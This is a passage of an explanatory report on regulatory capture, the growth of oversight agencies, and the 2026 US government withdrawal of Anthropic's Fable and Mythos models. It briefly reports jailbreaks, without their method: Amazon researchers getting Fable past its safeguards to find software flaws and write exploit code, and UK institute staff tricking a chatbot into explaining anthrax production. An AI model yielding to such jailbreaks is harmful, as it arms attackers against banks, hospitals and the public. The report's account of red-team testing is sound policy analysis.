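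Peltzman also doubts that industries usually acquire regulation. Businesses opposed most of the consumer, labour and environmental laws of the twentieth century. He thinks Stigler's theory better explains what happens once a regulator exists, because the industry then learns how to deal with the regulator and has a reason to defend what it has learned.

### How often capture happens

Famous cases cannot show how common capture is, because scholars chose them for their bad results. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that people also diagnose capture too easily. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so anyone looking for winners will nearly always find some. The book's example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that it would come to see things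 as the railways did. Historians have often quoted the letter as proof that the railways captured the Commission, but it shows only what Olney expected.

Before calling a regulator captured, Carpenter and Moss require the accuser to define the public interest in that case in terms that could be proved wrong. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately to cause at least an appreciable part of the change. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting this standard, but that even there the evidence of what the airlines did is incomplete.

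Wallach called this definition "exceptionally demanding" in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. Carpenter and Moss accept that it may lead them to miss some cases. Successful lobbying often happens in private, so a lack of proof is only weak evidence that a regulator is independent. But under a weaker standard, the midwives' licences would count as capture if they happened to raise midwives' pay.

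Carpenter and Moss also separate the question of whether an industry has influence from the question of whether the public would be better off without the regulation. In Moss and Carpenter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they express this with three quantities. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the further loss caused by capture. In the simplest case, capture is weak if

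C < B − K

and strong if C is greater than B − K. If a licence brings benefits of 10 and costs 4, capture that wastes another 3 still leaves the public 3 better off, so reform makes more sense than abolition. If capture wastes 8, the public would do better with no licence or a completely different one.

They suspect that most capture is weak, and their case studies support this for some agencies. One found that mine safety enforcement became stricter after well-publicised disasters and varied with the political leadership, which would be surprising if the mining companies were in control. Another examined a standard example of capture, the Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to widen the broadcasting band, and found essentially no evidence that broadcasters had used improper influence. Listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision. This weakens one accusation against the Commission,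 but it leaves open Hazlett's account of how the Radio Act came about.

Capture can also mean too little regulation. Moss and Carpenter think companies now put more effort into weakening rules than into shutting out competitors. If they are right, abolishing the regulator would give the industry the weaker rules it wanted.

### What made some regimes worse

Licensing regimes protected established firms most when they let a regulator decide whether the market needed another competitor. MCI and the would-be airlines had to argue that they should be allowed in, and the firms they would compete with could argue against them. A test of safety or competence, by contrast, does not limit how many applicants can pass. The FCC's registration scheme for telephone equipment worked this way, and an AI licence could too, although any test becomes a barrier if newcomers cannot afford it.

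Who decides also matters. A board needs advice from dentists, who know more than most people about whether a whitening treatment is dangerous, but it can get that advice without giving them a majority of the votes. A supervisor with no dental practice can ask whether a complaint concerns safety or price.

Outsiders need to be able to appeal a regulator's decisions. The makers of the Hush-A-Phone, and later MCI, won because judges with no stake in the telephone business could overrule the FCC. Applicants for radio licences had less protection. In 1930, according to the Federal Judicial Center, Congress told the appeals court to accept the Radio Commission's findings of fact if they were supported by substantial evidence and not clearly arbitrary. An agency can easily write reasons for its decisions. Pai described a case in which FCC staff wrote more than 100 pages to justify giving a television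 licence to one company, then used the same document as a template to justify giving it to another after the agency changed its mind.

Finally, licensing laws that never expire favour the people who already benefit from them. In 1971 the truckers did not have to persuade Congress of anything, because the existing rules would continue unless someone changed them. If a licensing law lapses unless the legislature renews it, the established firms have to win a vote to keep their protection. An expiry date helps only if renewal involves a real review. Broadcasting licences had end dates, but Henry Geller, a former general counsel of the FCC, concluded that the system for reviewing them at renewal had long been a failure.

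## Do oversight agencies expand for their own sake?

Some oversight agencies do expand for their own sake, but researchers have found less of this than the best-known theory of bureaucracy predicts. That theory comes from the economist William Niskanen, who assumed in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials want the largest budget they can get, because pay, staff and prestige tend to grow with it. Alfred Kahn is a counterexample, since he worked to close the Civil Aeronautics Board while he was its chairman. In the AI agencies that governments have set up since 2023, politicians made most of the changes.

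### Niskanen's budget-maximising agency

Suppose an agency carries out Q safety inspections a year, which are worth 100Q − Q² to the public and cost 60Q, both in thousands of dollars. Each extra inspection is worth less than the one before because the agency visits the most dangerous sites first. An extra inspection is worth about 100 − 2Q, which equals its cost of 60 when Q is 20. The public's surplus, or value minus cost, is greatest at 20 inspections.

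| Inspections | Value to the public | Cost | Public's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 30 | 2,100 | 1,800 | 300 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

Niskanen's agency carries out 40 inspections. The legislature knows what inspections are worth, but only the agency knows what they cost. As Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the agency looks for the largest output that costs just less than its value to the legislature, then exaggerates the cost of anything smaller. The last few inspections cost 60 each and are worth only about 20, and by the fortieth, the losses on the last 20 have cancelled the public's entire gain from the first 20. The agency cannot do more, because 41 inspections would cost 2,460 and be worth only 2,419.

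This works only if the legislature reveals how much it values inspections and then accepts or rejects a single offer. In 1983 the political scientists Miller and Moe argued that legislatures need not be so passive. Suppose the agency must name a price per inspection before the legislature says how many it will buy. At the true cost of 60, the legislature buys 20 and the agency's budget is 1,200. At an inflated price of 70, it buys 15 and the budget falls to 1,050. An agency that wants a large budget therefore does best to quote the true cost, and the public gets the efficient number of inspections.

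Niskanen (1996) later called his original framework clearly incomplete. He had come to think that officials maximise their discretionary budget, which is what remains after they pay for the work. In the example, such an agency would carry out only 20 inspections, the right number, but charge 1,600 for them, leaving 400 for extra staff, travel and better offices. The public's surplus disappears again. An agency can therefore serve itself without taking on more tasks.

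### Other things officials want

Anthony Downs had already described a wider range of motives in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). His "climbers" want power, income and prestige, and behave much like Niskanen's officials. "Conservers" want to keep what they have, so they avoid new tasks that could go wrong. Other officials mix self-interest with loyalty to a policy, their agency or society. Downs expected conservers to become more common as an agency aged and its growth slowed, because officials would have fewer promotions to compete for.

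Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, argued in 1991 that senior officials gain little from most of their agency's budget. If a welfare department pays out more in pensions, the money goes to pensioners and the department's managers get more work. He thought senior officials would rather run a small, expert unit close to political power and leave routine work to others. His theory, which he called "bureau-shaping", predicts that officials will sometimes support plans to move large parts of their department elsewhere, which Niskanen's original model cannot easily explain.

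Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) explains the behavior of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by its concern for its reputation. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States, and the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more evidence. Thalidomide then turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. The FDA became famous for keeping the drug off the US market, and in 1962 Congress gave the agency more power over new drugs. In Carpenter's account, a reputation for protecting the public brings an agency power and independence, so its officials guard that reputation even when this slows their work.

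### What tests of the theory found

Blais and Dion (1991), in *The budget-maximizing bureaucrat*, collected two decades of evidence, along with Niskanen's own reflections. Officials usually asked for more money, but it was much less clear that their requests determined what they got, or that larger budgets made them better off. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap, for instance, found in 1989 that US federal employees gained little in salary when their agencies grew faster. The Monkey Cage (2013), a political science blog, called the budget-maximizing model's record "mixed" and noted that any test must make an assumption about how closely the legislature supervises the agency. If a budget stays small, the officials may not have wanted more, or the legislature may have refused them.

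Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking officials what they want. *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002) found that senior US civil servants favoured less spending than the public did in most areas. This result would be surprising if officials generally wanted large budgets for their own sake, though people may hide selfish preferences in a survey.

### Mission creep in international bodies

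Officials do not always want their agency to expand, even in international organisations, which no single government controls. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore argued that these organisations often act independently of the states that created them. But they declined to adopt the "rather battered Niskanen hypothesis" that officials seek larger budgets. Many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe had opposed the expansion of their own organisations, which officials interested mainly in budgets would have welcomed.

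They thought expansion often came from the way experts define a problem. For example, the United Nations and the European Union began training police in non-Western countries to support democracy. Professional police are of limited use without courts and prisons, courts need lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law. The training course therefore became a plan to remake much of the state. Officials could take each of these steps without wanting a larger budget.

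The World Bank is a well-documented case of mission creep, the growth of an agency's tasks beyond those it was created for. Governments founded it in 1944 to finance reconstruction and development, and its early loans mostly funded projects such as dams, railways and power stations. Robert McNamara, its president from 1968 to 1981, greatly increased lending and directed more of it at reducing poverty. Barnett and Finnemore write that as "development" came to include rural development and basic needs, the Bank and similar institutions reorganised the economies of whole rural regions and intervened in family planning. In 2001 Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the Bank, argued that it had taken on too many tasks to be manageable.

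McNamara's part in this makes it a case of expansion from within, though member states had to supply much of the capital. It is harder to say whether the Bank expanded for its own sake. Its staff could sincerely believe that poor countries needed more than dams, and acting on that belief also gave them more influence. Barnett and Finnemore point to a lack of feedback as one reason the Bank did not correct itself. It kept using the same criteria despite a record of failed projects, and showed little interest in evaluating its results.

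### The AI agencies

The three best-known AI agencies have all changed since their creation, but in different directions.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding mandate | Assess the safety risks of advanced AI (2023) | Develop tests and guidance for AI safety (2023) | Help carry out the EU's AI Act (2024) |
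| Tasks in late 2026 | Research and testing, with a focus on national security | Unclassified testing, voluntary standards, support for US companies abroad | Supervise providers of general-purpose AI models |
| Staff and money | More than 100 technical staff, about $80 million a year | A small staff, about $10 million a year | More than 125 staff in 2025, paid for from the European Commission's budget |
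| Who made the main changes | Ministers | The president and the commerce secretary | EU lawmakers, partly at the Commission's request |

The British institute is the clearest example of growth, and ministers set its direction. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025), it was "handed the remit of national security" and gave up its work on bias, copyright and freedom of speech. It then hired cybercrime specialists for this new remit. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's experts tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, and reports that other countries now treat the institute as a model.

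The AI Security Institute's staff may still have welcomed its growth. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the institute calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world, with "direct lines" to the prime minister's office. It also says its chief technology officer is the prime minister's adviser on AI. Dunleavy thought senior officials wanted this kind of small, expert team close to power. But job advertisements are meant to attract applicants, so this one is weak evidence of why the institute grew.

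The opposite has happened to the American agency. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory. In February 2025, the Trump administration was reportedly planning to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, including people at the institute (Fortune, 2025). That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". It got its present name after President Trump ordered agencies to refer to AI as "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026).

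Its tasks changed along with its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but also assigns the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A safety agency now has the job of opposing some safety rules. This may count as mission creep, but politicians assigned the new task.

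The centre's directors have not had time to expand it either. One lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. In June an executive order assigned classified testing of AI models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. In October, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, while a Commerce official said that Lutnick had, six months earlier, invited two White House officials to help run the centre.

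Many people have asked for the centre to grow, most of them from outside it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. Representative Jay Obernolte thought it needed nearly $100 million a year, and in June a House committee advanced his bill to establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, also asked for it to get more funding. A company might do so because it wants competent testing or because it expects favourable treatment.

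One official request also seems to fit Niskanen's theory, but it is weak evidence of what NIST's officials would have requested themselves. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents a plan to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million and cut NIST's laboratory programmes from about $844 million to $729 million. Before the request reached Congress, the Commerce Department and the White House had adjusted it to fit the administration's priorities, so it shows what the president's staff wanted.

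The NSA has shown more interest in expanding. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) appeared in August, two months after the executive order gave the agency its role in testing. The NSA may need wide access to do that job well, but such access would also increase its influence over AI companies. Economists who accepted Niskanen's theory often recommended competition between agencies as a remedy. In this case, competition has weakened the agency that published its findings and strengthened one that works largely in secret.

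The EU AI Office is the closest example of an agency seeking to expand its own power. The European Commission created it in 2024 within its digital department. EU lawmakers then gave the Commission power to supervise general-purpose AI models through the Office and, from August 2026, to fine their providers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the Office also supervise many AI products built on those models, instead of leaving them to national regulators. The Commission was asking for more power for itself, although a single supervisor could also spare companies from dealing with regulators in 27 countries. The same proposal would delay many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. An agency interested only in its own power would be unlikely to want fewer rules to enforce, so pressure from industry and member states probably mattered too.

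Overall, politicians have redirected the British and American agencies, the American one has also lost influence, and the EU's has expanded somewhat from within. But the oldest of these agencies is only three years old, whereas the World Bank was more than 20 when McNamara arrived. A new agency that its government keeps renaming has had little chance to develop interests of its own.

### Agencies that do too little

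An agency can also fail by being too weak to act. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, although the United States has far more of the leading AI companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre was only peripherally involved when the government decided in 2026 which new models companies could release. Others withheld the money and authority, so the centre's weakness can be explained without assuming its officials were self-interested.

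Self-interest can still make an agency with enough power too cautious. Suppose a new product is worth 10 to the public but has a 5 per cent chance of causing harm worth 100. The public gains 5 on average if it is approved. If the official deciding gets credit worth 1 for approving it and blame worth 100 if it causes harm, the official loses 4 on average by approving it, and so refuses. Critics of the FDA make this complaint, because patients harmed by an approved drug are usually easier to identify than those who die waiting for a useful one.

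The same official would approve a dangerous product if the blame fell differently. Suppose the chance of harm is 20 per cent, so approval leaves the public worse off by 10 on average. Blocking the product brings an angry call from the president's office, worth 3 in blame. A later disaster would bring the official only 10 in blame because many people share responsibility, so approval brings an average of just 1 in blame after subtracting the credit. The official therefore approves the product. In both cases the official is protecting a career, and neither decision makes the agency larger.

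Barnett and Finnemore describe a case of excessive caution in Bosnia in the 1990s. The Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians in "safe areas", but UN officials were afraid to take sides because they thought the organisation's influence depended on its neutrality. Yasushi Akashi, the UN's envoy, had succeeded with a neutral approach in Cambodia and kept to it in Bosnia, where critics thought force would have worked. The officials' wish to protect the UN's standing contributed to the failure, but so did disagreement among member states about what they wanted the UN to do.

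It is similarly unclear why CAISI has not published the results of some of its tests. In June, after reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on advanced models, Senator Budd asked the White House in a letter to let it continue (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Later items on NIST's website include draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027, and assessments of Chinese models. Publishing the faults of a Chinese model is unlikely to anger the White House or an American company. If the reports are right, the centre's staff did not choose to withhold the findings, but officials who depend on the White House for their jobs would have had reason to do so anyway.

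## What happened when the US government began to clear AI models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models and got OpenAI to hold back a third, although no law required either company to seek approval before releasing a model. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that companies in practice need the government's approval to release a product. The White House denies granting such approval. The public record shows that a few officials had wide discretion and used it largely in secret, but not that they used it to benefit themselves.

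### The quarrel before June

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and control of autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using the models. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first time the government had applied that label to a US business. The label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in Pentagon work. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026).

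In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find unknown software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. The company first gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their own systems. Officials approved a list of 111 more, and Anthropic then added about 50, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that this damaged trust, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released its next models. Security officials therefore had a complaint separate from the Pentagon's.

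### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government up to 30 days of early access to a covered model. The government and the developer would choose "trusted partners" to receive it next.

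The 30-day period ends when those partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. The order does not define a trusted partner or set a deadline for a wider release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump held that draft back because he feared it would slow innovation. The Brennan Center cites reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, dropped his opposition once the period was shortened.

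Trump also ruled out using the framework to create a mandatory licence. However, that promise covers only the section on releasing models. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls. Companies cannot enforce the promise in court, because the order creates no legal rights.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cited a person close to Anthropic who said the government had tested Fable and approved its release. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that officials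 had not objected.

Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak on 11 June. At least five other companies also called officials. Amazon was reporting a company in which it had invested at least $13 billion. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request.

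By Anthropic's account, officials called the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. An administration official told Axios that officials had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick told him that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

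Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence. He cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds some factual basis for the security risk but no precedent for such a broad licence requirement.

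It is also doubtful whether the law covers use of a model over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who receives an answer has not received the model, much as a cloud computing customer does not receive the computer. The department could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by using its answers to train another model. At least one Anthropic customer sued to overturn the order.

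Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then called CAISI, rejected the company's first fixes. On 26 June Lutnick let a set of US organisations use Mythos again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. In return, the company had promised to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on how it released future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

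### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began a limited preview with around 20 partners on 26 June. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

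A source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to go ahead after more testing by CAISI, and the company announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave Congress a different impression that month. A congressman asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A developer can therefore decline to take part, but doing so risks an export-control letter.

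The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

### The case for intervening

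Mythos could help criminals or foreign governments attack banks, hospitals and telephone networks. Anthropic considered models of this class too dangerous for general release, and only safeguards kept Fable's users from the same abilities. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes the workaround as unlocking the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that was true, officials had good reason to act within hours, because withdrawing a model does not undo an attack already carried out with it. Even an official who thought an attack unlikely could reasonably have wanted the model offline while experts checked.

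The technical evidence that has since come out is weaker than that. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. A Chinese intelligence service would not have needed Fable for either task. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside specialists agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Other cybersecurity experts told the administration in an open letter that competing models had the same weakness.

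The administration says it ran its own tests. On 18 June, members of the House asked the Commerce Department to explain its technical evaluation and the factual basis for the risk it had cited (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The evidence made public so far justifies a pause of a few days better than keeping the models offline for almost three weeks. But the government's specialists found the first fixes inadequate, and they may have had reasons they could not publish.

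### Discretion, insiders and missing rules

Writing for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to the president's unchecked discretion. He gives two hypothetical examples of what a system with secret rules would permit. The administration could give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. The president could also block one company's model and clear one from a competitor in which his family had invested.

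Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an essay written before the withdrawal, focuses more on the risk that officials and leading companies will help each other. A chokepoint is a place in a network that others have to pass through, so whoever controls it can reward allies and punish enemies. The essay argues that leading developers could welcome a voluntary partnership with the White House because it would let them help write the rules and would protect them from smaller competitors. One law firm was already urging clients to position themselves to become trusted partners.

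Events have supported only part of this prediction. The government badly hurt Anthropic, one of the largest developers, and OpenAI disliked the restrictions on its own model. But after the dispute, Anthropic had closer ties to the government than before, and it began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a standard for judging jailbreaks. So far there is no evidence that smaller developers have lost business as a result.

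Dean Ball's criticism would apply even if every official were honest and impartial. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that the executive order had really created a licensing system, and that nobody, including the administration, knew its requirements. SmarterX notes that Ball had helped write the administration's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, so he was not a habitual opponent of the White House, though he was not neutral either. The reason reported for restricting GPT-5.6 illustrates his point. An unnamed source told Axios that the government had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, according to thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. That could mean matching Mythos overall or merely reproducing some of its findings, and a developer that does not know which standard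 applies cannot prepare to meet it.

The documented harms are smaller than the ones critics warn about. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable for 19 days, and the new safeguard blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old one did. Most of OpenAI's customers waited about two more weeks for GPT-5.6. Nobody has documented officials clearing a model as a political favour or making secret demands about what a model may tell its users.

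### A shutdown power in law

Congress could replace these improvised controls with legislation. The AI Kill Switch Act, which had been introduced by August 2026, would create a statutory power to shut models down. Conner calls it and another bill, the Frontier Act, early attempts to deal with the problem. He thinks the president may need a power to restrict models, but only with limits that officials did not have to observe in June.

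| Limit that Conner wants | What happened in June and July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Restrictions are temporary | The Commerce Department decided when to lift the controls and can reimpose them |
| Officials must disclose them | Lutnick sent a private letter, which Bloomberg obtained and published |
| Companies can go to court | A customer sued, while Anthropic complied and negotiated |
| Congress can override them | Members of Congress sent questions and held a hearing |

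A new law would restrain officials only if it also covered the powers they already have. Otherwise they could avoid its limits by sending another export-control letter. Conner therefore wants the same safeguards to apply "regardless of the authority used".

### What would show self-dealing

The administration gained from its intervention. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models, computing power for government research, and staff to work on the government's priorities. Other developers became more cautious. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person familiar with the events told Axios.

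Kessler's bureau was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, as Niskanen's theory of bureaucracy would predict. But according to S&P Global, the bureau had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. An agency trying to expand at every opportunity would probably have used the blacklist more.

It is harder to tell whether the public gained. Anthropic now blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but this protects few people if weaker models can do the same work. Nobody knows whether the withdrawal prevented an attack.

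Courts can still restrain the government, as the ruling on the Pentagon's designation shows. But developers have less reason to sue over one model when they may soon need the same officials to clear the next. To protect their licence renewals, radio stations similarly followed regulators' informal wishes.

The Pentagon dispute gave officials a possible motive for punishing Anthropic. But the administration was on better terms with OpenAI and still held back GPT-5.6, which counts against simple retaliation. OpenAI was treated more mildly, as officials made a request before its launch instead of issuing an order after it. This may have been favouritism, or officials may have learned from the trouble of withdrawing a model already in use. The Brennan Center reports that some AI developers made large donations to Trump or to projects linked to him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.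 The donations gave officials a reason to favour those companies, but do not show that they did.

Better evidence of self-dealing would be a case where officials treated two models with similar test results differently, in line with donations or their own investments. Records of the June negotiations could show whether anyone asked Anthropic for something unrelated to security, such as a concession to the Pentagon. The names of the trusted partners would show whether they run important systems or only have connections in the White House.

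Other records could support the officials' account. Kessler told Congress that the June decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and said that CAISI makes such assessments. Jassy spoke to Bessent on 11 June and Anthropic had Lutnick's letter by the following evening, so any evaluation of the jailbreak itself must have been quick. A test report that predates the letter and shows that the jailbreak gave users abilities they could not get elsewhere would be strong evidence that officials acted for the reason they gave.

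## Would the rules that AI firms ask for shield them from competitors?

Some of the rules that AI firms asked for in 2026 could shield them from competitors, especially a broad exemption from antitrust law and limits on models that anyone can download. The safety duties in state law protect them less because small developers are exempt. Researchers have found more signs of AI firms trying to weaken rules than using them to keep others out, although most of this evidence predates the 2026 proposals.

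### What studies of capture have found

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, but to nobody then working for a company that builds general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared that firms would get weak rules or none, whereas Stigler's theory predicts that firms will seek strict rules as a barrier to entry. Only three discussed competition between firms. One thought AI companies had no reason yet to build barriers, because they had not sold their products successfully. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars.

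The first of these reasons is out of date. Karpf notes that by September 2026 Anthropic had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The second still applies to newcomers that train their own frontier models, but not to small firms that adapt existing ones. A former congressional staffer suggested a motive that fits today's large companies better. They may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

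Interviews suit this subject because much lobbying happens in private. But 17 interviews, with people chosen partly for convenience, can show only which tactics informed people have noticed, not how common those tactics are or how often they work. Most interviewees did not think that firms had captured US AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding otherwise.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying and hiring former officials, and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. The most common pro-industry argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. This also suggests that firms mostly wanted fewer rules.

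These counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles drawn from a collection shared among experts, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 Reuters articles found by a systematic search. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The list also includes breaking existing laws, which Carpenter and Moss would not count as capture unless it changed policy. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so their list is more useful as a guide to what to look for.

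US agencies often invite public comments on proposed rules, and companies could use these to swamp officials with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) extracted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments alone. However, citation counts do not show which comments officials followed, and a company that can get a private meeting may not need to put its best evidence in a public comment.

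There are still good theoretical reasons to worry. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws on Stigler's theory to argue that new technology laws tend to entrench established firms. Dickinson would rather leave most problems to the general law on fraud, contracts and injury, which is harder for one industry to shape. But courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

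### What the firms asked for in 2026

Anthropic made the most detailed proposals. In June, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control or automate AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). He went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

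In November Amodei proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Stanton (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, which could revive stalled AI legislation. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that OpenAI had called for US-led international technical standards.

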